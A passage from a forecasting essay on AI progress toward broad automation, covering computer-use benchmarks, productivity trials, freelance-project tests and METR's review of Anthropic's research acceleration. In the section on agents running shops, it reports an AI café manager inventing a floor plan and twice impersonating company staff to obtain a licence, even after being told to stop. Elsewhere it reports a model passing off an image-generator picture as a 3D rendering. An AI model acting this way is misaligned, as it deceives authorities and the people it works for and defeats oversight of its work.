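| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | listed by Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
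| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | not given | 72.6% |

Systems with a partial score close to GPT-6 Astra's completed about 30% of workflows in full. Simular Sai had a partial score of 73.0% and completed 28%, and Claude Opus 5 at a lower effort setting had a partial score of 73.1% and completed 33%. OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's rate of full completion, but it is probably similar.

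In late November, Snorkel AI's leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 twice at maximum effort, with 31.4% and 44.3%, without explanation. The June and August releases differ in their tasks and grading, which might account for the gap. Anthropic also modified the tasks and grading when it ran Claude Fable 5.1, so that score isn't directly comparable either. The rate of full completion has therefore risen to between one and a half times and a little more than twice its June level.

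### Turning the gap into a delay

In July 2025, METR used scores from existing tests to compare time horizons across domains. For computer use, it used OSWorld and WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks and gives them the structure of each page as text. Horizons on these two tests were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, mathematics and science questions, but were growing at similar rates. As of March 2025, they were about 50 times shorter. METR thought poor tools for clicking might explain the result on OSWorld, but that wouldn't obviously explain the one on WebArena.

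If both horizons double at the same pace, the delay between them is

delay = D × log₂ R

where D is the doubling time and R is the ratio between the horizons. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so computer use is about 23 months behind if horizons double every four months, and about 40 months behind if they double every seven. METR's own estimate was about two years. The full range of 40 to 100 gives 21 to 27 months at the faster pace, which is a fairly small difference for such an uncertain ratio.

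The delay grows if computer use also improves more slowly. Write D_s for the doubling time in software, D_c for the one in computer use, and k for the number of doublings software still needs to reach some target length. The delay at that target is

D_c × log₂ R + (D_c − D_s) × k

If time horizons double every four months in software and every seven months in computer use, and the gap between them is 50-fold, computer use would take 40 months to reach software's current horizon. It would reach a horizon five doublings beyond that 55 months after software does. METR found that Tesla's self-driving improved far more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, closing a 50-fold gap would take more than nine years.

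METR had little evidence on which of these cases applies. It called its OSWorld estimate highly uncertain because it had only overall scores and had to assume that success falls with task length at the same rate as in software tasks. It also had data on too few domains with short time horizons to know whether such domains tend to catch up.

The newer results allow a rough check. METR's method for tests with only an overall score, simplified by treating every OSWorld 2.0 task as 1.6 hours long, gives Claude Opus 4.8 a horizon of about 20 minutes. The same calculation on the original OSWorld gives the model 12 minutes, so the two tests roughly agree. Claude Opus 5 comes out at 39 or 74 minutes, depending on which of its two results is right. The best software horizon in autumn 2026 was about a work-week (40 hours), still 30 to 60 times longer than Opus 5's horizon on OSWorld 2.0.

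By this estimate, computer use has improved about as fast as software but is still behind. The horizon was a minute or two in March 2025, so reaching 39 to 74 minutes by July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 came out, implies a doubling every three to four months. The calculation compares different models and depends on a slope borrowed from METR. Success on OSWorld 2.0 seems to depend less on task length than that slope assumes. If so, the shorter of these horizons are overestimates and the gap with software is wider than estimated.

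A lasting 50-fold gap could delay broad competence. On the previous section's faster trend, AI can complete software tasks that take a person a work-year by mid-2028. A 23-month lag would put computer-use tasks of that length in mid-2030. TED-AI might not arrive until about then, unless automated AI researchers closed the gap sooner.

### Patel's case for slow progress

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, said he expected computer use to improve slowly. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him that reliable agents would arrive by the end of 2026. As Patel described their forecast, an agent told to do a user's taxes would search email and shopping records, request missing invoices, check doubtful expenses with the user and file the form. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an agent could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent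 manager could in a week.

Part of his argument was that training agents by trial and error is slow and expensive. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job correctly, and it has to process a stream of images, which takes more computing power than text. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per OSWorld 2.0 task, or about $350 for each task it finished. But Simular, which co-authored the test, reports about $16 per task for its own agent, or $56 per finished task. Developers can also reward an agent before it finishes, because a program can score partial progress, as OSWorld 2.0 does with its checkpoints. So far, though, agents have been much better at earning partial credit than at finishing tasks.

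Patel also pointed to a lack of data. The internet supplied vast amounts of text to train language models, but there is no comparable record of people using software. OSWorld scores still doubled in about a year. According to Wiblin, Anthropic had trained its models directly on computer use, so companies may have been able to make the data they lacked. Patel doubted that models could simply generate their own practice material, and the experience of Yuan and colleagues partly supports him on long tasks. When they asked a language model to propose workflows, it produced unrealistic files and strings of unrelated operations, and trained people ended up designing about 90% of the tasks.

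His remaining reason was that simple ideas take a long time to get working. By his count, two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the central idea was just to train models on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. He expected computer use to be harder. Scores on the short tasks in the original OSWorld took about as long, roughly two years, to rise from 12% to above the human baseline. He had also said that impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 would be compatible with his view.

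The forecast that Patel disputed now looks too early. In late November 2026, with a month to go, agents finished fewer than half of workflows much shorter than his tax job. His own date looks reasonable. Based on the rough horizons above, agents are five or six doublings from completing a 40-hour computer task at 50% success, counting from July 2026. They would get there in spring or summer 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, and between mid-2029 and early 2030 if it doubles every seven. A business would need an agent to succeed far more than half the time before trusting it with taxes, so Patel's date is uncertain even at the faster pace.

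In his reply to the post, Daniel Kokotajlo mostly agreed with this part. He expected a superhuman coder in early 2028, which he considered roughly equivalent to Patel's tax milestone. He disagreed mainly about how quickly other abilities would follow once AI was speeding up AI research. Two people can therefore agree about when computer use will become reliable and still expect superintelligence at very different dates.

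### Whether the lag has closed

The lag in computer use has largely disappeared on tasks that take people a few minutes. OpenAI's own example of a use for its low-priced model is entering invoices into accounting software, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, as saturated for specialised agents on simpler tasks within one app.

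The gap between agents and people reappeared when researchers lengthened the tasks, and it isn't limited to Linux. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports on a new test that covers Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. The test's developers also found significant gaps on long workflows.

Difficulty using a mouse may not be the main reason agents still fail. Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks from 55 fields, lets agents use a terminal as well as graphical programs, and only about a third of its public tasks name graphical software as the main tool. Even so, the best pass rate on Snorkel AI's list is about 47%, close to the top result on OSWorld 2.0. The two tests differ in many ways, but if using a mouse were the main obstacle, agents would probably do clearly better where they can avoid it.

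Agents already avoid the graphical interface when they can. Yuan and colleagues found that 78% of GPT-5.5's activity involved code, files and direct connections to programs, and that it did worse when a constraint appeared only on the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives an agent on OSWorld 2.0 typed commands for inspecting files and running scripts, and a mouse for everything else.

Misplaced clicks therefore shouldn't delay an automated coder much. But an agent that forgets a constraint or fails to check a result would spoil an experiment as easily as an expense claim. Software tasks may suit agents better because a broken program often crashes or fails a test, while an expense claim with the wrong amount can go through unnoticed. A badly designed experiment can also run without errors, so the parts of research that depend on judgement may be more like filing an expense claim than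 like the coding tasks on METR's chart.

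## Trials and field studies of AI at work

Trials and field studies can measure how much more people get done when they use AI at work, which an AI's high scores on prepared tasks don't show. In a randomised trial, chance decides who may use AI, or for which tasks, so AI is the likely cause of any consistent difference in the results. Researchers can also follow people who started using AI in the ordinary course of their jobs.

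### METR's trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

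The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. If time horizons double every four months, they have doubled nearly five times since the middle of that trial. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing the developers in the trial. The survey covered different people, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier findings in mind.

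In August 2025 METR started a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the returning developers' interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven and 80% on the other three. If the developer holds back those three, the trial measures a saving of 10% instead of 31%.

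METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led to more refusals. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), recent models speed developers up materially. This claim is plausible, but it rests as much on developers' own accounts as on the times METR measured.

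METR has considered shorter experiments with better pay and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also have some developers give up AI entirely while others use it for everything, but it expects even fewer people to agree to that. The problem is likely to get worse as AI improves, since the people who gain most from it are the least willing to go without.

### A laboratory trial with novices

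*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' high scores on biology benchmarks carry over to physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time. Of the people with models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

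These percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could not have detected a modest benefit, but other results suggest there was one. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

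The benefit looks larger for work done on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory, participants had trouble getting accurate answers for the more technical steps, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle the equipment.

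This matters only indirectly for the date of superintelligence, which doesn't require manual skill. But it shows that models that more than triple people's scores on screen may help them much less in practice, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

Field studies can follow more people than trials, and for longer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it goes in.

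The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Two other methods, which compare users only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of 14% to 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think those methods attribute too much of the growth in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. It is therefore fairly clear that AI raised output, but uncertain by how much.

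In a study by He and colleagues, developers produced only about 12% more when they first took up AI. The gain grew as they used it, and after about nine months they produced twice as much as before. A trial lasting a few weeks would have measured only the small early gain. The later growth could have come from practice or from better models. The researchers could not separate the two, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 during the study.

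A target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Neither check shows that the added code was useful, and AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job.

The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. METR's first trial also used mature projects, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures.

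All this code still had to be reviewed. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. Reviewers approved more changes without comment, and the company passed much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company had to reverse did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

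So human attention limited output within months, and the company partly got around that limit, also within months, by automating review as well. The case can be cited as evidence for either slow or fast progress. Much depends on whether AI review is good enough, which He and colleagues could judge only from coarse measures.

The company was an unusually favourable place for AI. It put no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its gain as an upper bound for the industry. Even there, developers were slow to make full use of the tools. Average spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure works out to about $19 per pull request, which is small compared with an engineer's pay.

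Field data like these reflect a firm's habits as well as what AI can do. A firm that spends $42 per developer might have reached the limit of what AI can do for it, or it might still benefit from using more, as this company could in the summer of 2025. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence that AI can't do the work.

### From code written to software released

A pull request is only a step towards a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain remains after the later steps, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study too many people were using AI privately for a fair comparison within the same year. The table gives the combined effect of three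 generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The first row is probably the least informative, since an agent can easily write many unnecessary lines of code. The drop from 2.8 times as many commits to 1.3 times as many releases is more informative. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the steps that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They estimate from this pattern that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other.

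To see how strong this effect is, suppose that one stage of the work combines AI output A and human effort H, that the two start out equally important, and that both begin at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is what the stage produces, also 1 at the start. Doubling A raises Y by 21%. Making A infinite raises it by only 26%, because human effort is still at its old level. The equal weights are only for illustration, but with any weights there is a ceiling as long as people keep doing their part at the old speed. If agents took over the reviewing and launching too, the ceiling would rise or disappear.

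The figure for releases could also be too low, because releases lag behind code and some may not be out yet. But people don't necessarily want what is released. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had increased broadly since mid-2025 in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of apps reached almost nobody. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

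Demirer and colleagues caution that their figures may not apply outside software. AI research produces tested ideas rather than apps, so its progress doesn't depend on downloads. Other steps would limit it, such as running experiments, and the 30% figure therefore doesn't apply directly to the speed of AI progress.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whether AI agents could complete whole freelance projects alone. They bought finished work, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, together with the brief and the files needed to do the job. After discarding unsuitable material, they had 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken over 100 hours.

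An agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. For each project, three human judges compare the two results and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that an agent could satisfy every item and still produce unprofessional work.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Judges found almost half of all submissions poor in quality and more than a third incomplete, including eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents did best at editing audio, generating images, writing reports and coding interactive charts. GPT-5 succeeded on only about two more projects when it worked through typed commands than when it operated a desktop.

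The latest published score is much higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the top figure as 16.1% in early July.

Part of this rise came from a better setup for the agents. They had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it had no more objections or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run. But Opus 4.8 had the same tools and the same critic, so Fable 5's lead over it probably reflects a real difference between the models.

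A rough way to extend the trend is to use the odds of success, or successes per failure, which rose about sevenfold in eight months, from 0.026 to 0.19. At that rate, agents would succeed on half of the projects in early 2027 and on 90% in autumn 2027. The true dates are likely to be later, because the trend has only two points and the better working conditions account for some of the rise. Still, the 2.5% success rate in October 2025 alone gave little reason to expect 15.8% by the following July.

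Even a perfect score would not amount to TED-AI, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Epoch AI's Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on this index and similar tests rise. But they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could automate an entire profession.

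Agents in the index also succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, which complicates the use of time horizons. They still can't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some coding jobs that would take a person hours. A time-horizon trend that reaches a work-year in 2028 therefore gives little idea of which freelance jobs agents will be able to do by then.

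Because human judging is expensive, the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. It had tuned the judge to match human verdicts on earlier AI models' work, but on newer models' work the judge accepted two to three times as many projects as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom and, instead of rendering it, made a polished picture with an image generator. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it, and AI agents are still bad at this kind of computer use.

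### Agents in charge of shops and events

Some experimenters give agents an open-ended goal in the real world and leave them to pursue it. Wiblin describes several of these experiments in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July. In one of them, AI Village, groups of models have raised $2,000 for charity, attracted 23 people to an event they organised in a San Francisco park, and sold $200 worth of merchandise. Earlier models forgot what they were doing and made little progress unless a person intervened. Newer ones keep going but spend too much time planning.

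Andon Labs put an AI called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona arranged the electricity and broadband, and manages two baristas through Slack. It usually orders enough food and coffee, but it sometimes misses the order deadline, and it once ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. More seriously, it invented a floor plan for its outdoor seating application and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. When the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

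In its first two months, the café sold about $10,400 worth of coffee and pastries, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. At a San Francisco shop that the company runs the same way, the balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Wiblin thinks the shop's AI manager handles daily operations fairly well but almost entirely neglects long-term strategy.

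These losses are hard to interpret because many new cafés with human managers also lose money, and Andon Labs didn't run a similar café with a human manager for comparison. The experiments are more useful for finding kinds of mistakes that a test designer might not have thought of, such as an AI manager committing the same fraud twice.

Simulations are less realistic than field studies but make comparison easier. In Vending-Bench 2, a model gets $500 to run an imaginary vending machine business. In mid-2025 the best models finished with about $1,000, and a year later with about $10,000. The test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The most profitable strategies are ruthless, and some recent models have earned less because their developers trained them to behave more ethically, so earnings don't measure ability alone.

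### Clean tasks and messy work

Wiblin considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Clean tasks, such as most coding and mathematics problems, have a clear goal and a quick way to check the result. In messy work, such as running a company, part of the job is deciding what deserves attention, and decisions may take months to show their effects. AI companies can't train models on such work with automatic checks, as they do with code, so Wiblin expects models to be worse at it and probably to improve more slowly.

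Claude Fable 5 has scored much better on well-specified tasks than on whole projects or simulated office work. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, graders preferred the human professional's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. Those graders were AI systems and may have been too generous, as the Center for AI Safety's judge was. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole projects and human judges, Fable 5 succeeded 15.8% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files and conflicting demands, it fully completed a task about 3% of the time.

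Wiblin says that almost everyone accepts that the gap exists, but that people disagree about how much it will hold back the replacement of human staff. There is no common scale for comparing progress in café management with progress in coding, so existing tests can't show whether the gap is narrowing. He saw the gap as the only evidence from 2026 that pointed to a later date for AGI. He thought the rest outweighed it, and moved his own forecast about a year earlier.

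Some evidence suggests that AI is improving quickly at messy work. Vending-Bench profits grew severalfold in a year, and the work in the Remote Labor Index is much harder to check automatically than code. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found that AI had mostly improved gradually and across many tasks at once, with few abrupt jumps in narrow areas. If that holds for messier work too, scores on tests like the Remote Labor Index should pass through the middle of the range before AI can take over most remote jobs, which would give forecasters some warning. But the sample contains only tasks that a language model could in principle do in text, which leaves out much of what went wrong in the café.

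How long the gap lasts may depend on whether training on clean tasks also makes AI much better at messy work. If it does, companies could reach human level at both by continuing what they already do. If it helps only a little, they could end up with AI that is superhuman at programming but still mediocre at management. Wiblin has seen no public evidence that settles this, though he thinks the companies may know more from their own experiments. He would change his mind considerably if Andon Labs' businesses began to make a profit in competition with human managers.

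The gap would delay TED-AI regardless, because many remote jobs are messy, but it would delay the earlier milestones only if AI research is messy too. Wiblin thinks AI research may include important messy tasks, on which AI could lag many years behind its performance in software. An AI company can count the lines of code its models write, but measuring how well they decide what to study next is much harder.

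## Measurements of AI research inside the companies

Most AI research happens inside companies that keep their data secret, so outsiders have had to guess how much AI speeds it up. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. On 5 November METR reported that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the increase.

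### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know whether progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to prevent further speed-up.

Zvi reproduces METR's summary of what it had access to. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power (compute) used for training, records of how efficient training had become, headcount, code output, spending on agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times, with some especially sensitive topics excluded, and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration. Anthropic declined a few of METR's requests for information.

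In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

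METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors might have welcomed reports of rapid progress. But it also had an incentive to report slower progress, because a fast enough pace would trigger demanding commitments under its safety policy. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its finding probably did not just reflect its expectations.

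### A steeper line since October 2025

The main evidence that Anthropic left in the report comes from its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since around October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's summary of this result, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

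The estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside the company can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. They strongly affect the slope because they are the last points on the steeper part of the line, which covers only a year. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 earlier put the speed-up at 1.7, and METR says its figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

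METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks, and without certain models. Almost every version still showed a roughly twofold speed-up, according to podcast host Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

Toby Ord, by contrast, attributes part of the rise in the same scores to the size of one training run. Anthropic's Mythos came from a much larger run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In effect, he assumes that about half a year's worth of the past year's gains won't recur until the next big increase in scale.

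METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but Ord could still be right. Training runs grow in steps, so one very large run can fit the long-term trend and still make scores rise unusually quickly in a single year.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. That is a reason to lean towards METR's number, but outsiders cannot examine this evidence. On the published scores alone, 1.4 seems about as defensible as 1.9.

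Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. METR also notes that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its later growth look faster. A company that is behind can progress by adopting what others have already worked out, but it has less left to adopt as it catches up.

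However, the index may miss real gains. METR points out that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though models have begun to solve problems that had gone unsolved for decades.

METR estimates a speed-up factor of about two, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Its team disagreed somewhat about this. Ord's figure falls within that range, so he disputes METR's best guess but not what METR considers possible.

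### AI's share of the speed-up

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this figure very uncertain. If the causes' effects multiply, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up overall progress by the same factor.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Some of the remaining evidence is what researchers told METR about their own work. One said people were finding promising directions only because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Researchers also described early signs of Claude doing major research on its own in several parts of the training process, although METR was told most of the speed-up still comes from AI helping people.

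The timing also roughly fits, since progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. However, Anthropic must have done much of the work on its late 2025 models before then, so AI can't easily explain why the acceleration started. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and thinks AI's share has grown since. More hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez they can't explain why it has lasted.

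METR also looked for anything that might hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, data, and compute for both training and experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding changed several times in eleven weeks as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell what changed METR's mind.

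Anthropic's statements have moved towards METR's. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. In August its public risk report said the speed-up was less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, just under the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

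McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with the company's own analysis in the following weeks. Rodriguez says that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold. This confirmation is useful because Anthropic can see all the evidence, but it is not purely a second measurement of the same thing, since the company based it partly on what it expects from its next models.

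### Why a twelvefold uplift isn't twelvefold progress

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects on their own work. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which employees used emoji reactions to show how much the latest model sped them up. In October 2026 they reported working about 12 times as fast, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

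METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Developers in METR's trial thought AI had helped them when it had slowed them down, which shows how wrong such answers can be.

People may also be thinking of the work that AI helps with most. Tadepalli, an economist, wrote an earlier review of METR's report in eight hours and estimates that it would have taken a full working week without AI. He says he might be tempted to report that roughly fivefold speed-up if asked about his productivity, though it applies to one burst of work rather than his whole job. He also suspects that the form of the question affects the answer, since someone who says they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they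 are 1,100% more productive.

Counts of code avoid the problem of self-reports, but they measure only one part of the job. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. This was his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

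To see why eight times the code is not eight times the research, suppose that research depends equally on coding and on other work, such as choosing questions and interpreting results. One simple way to write this is

research output = √(code × other work)

Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. The two kinds of work may be harder to substitute than this formula assumes. If every result needs a fixed amount of each, and a researcher used to spend half the day coding, even instant coding could only double the output of research and, as a commenter on Kwa's note observed, of useful code. So the eightfold rise suggests that researchers are using more code for each result, used to spend most of their time coding, or are producing a lot of code that is worth less. The last possibility is serious because Demirer and colleagues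 found that releases on GitHub rose far less than lines of code.

The effect shrinks again when we go from individual researchers to the whole company. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still needs chips to run it and has to wait for the result. The extra ideas people try may also be worse than the ones they would have tried anyway. And some progress comes from larger training runs, which don't speed up just because researchers work faster.

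Suppose, for illustration, that half of a company's progress comes from larger training runs, which continue at the old pace. The other half comes from research, which depends equally on researchers' output and on compute for experiments. If researchers' output rises twelvefold and compute grows as before, research speeds up by √12, or about 3.5, and total progress by

0.5 + 0.5 × 3.5 ≈ 2.2

With these invented shares, even a true twelvefold uplift would only about double the pace. A more detailed model by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, shows a similar pattern. Tadepalli calculates that, in this model, a sevenfold uplift produces an overall speed-up of about 1.6. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and after METR's report he said he had been seriously wrong.

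### How much research agents do themselves

Anthropic also measures how much of its research work AI "leads", under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for some caution.

The index alone can't explain a large speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking any human time and the rest took as long as before, researchers would work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any gain beyond that would have to come from faster work on the remaining 74%. This is consistent with what METR heard, that AI mainly assists researchers and seldom replaces them. The tasks that Claude leads may also be the easier ones, in which case they account for less than 26% of the work's value.

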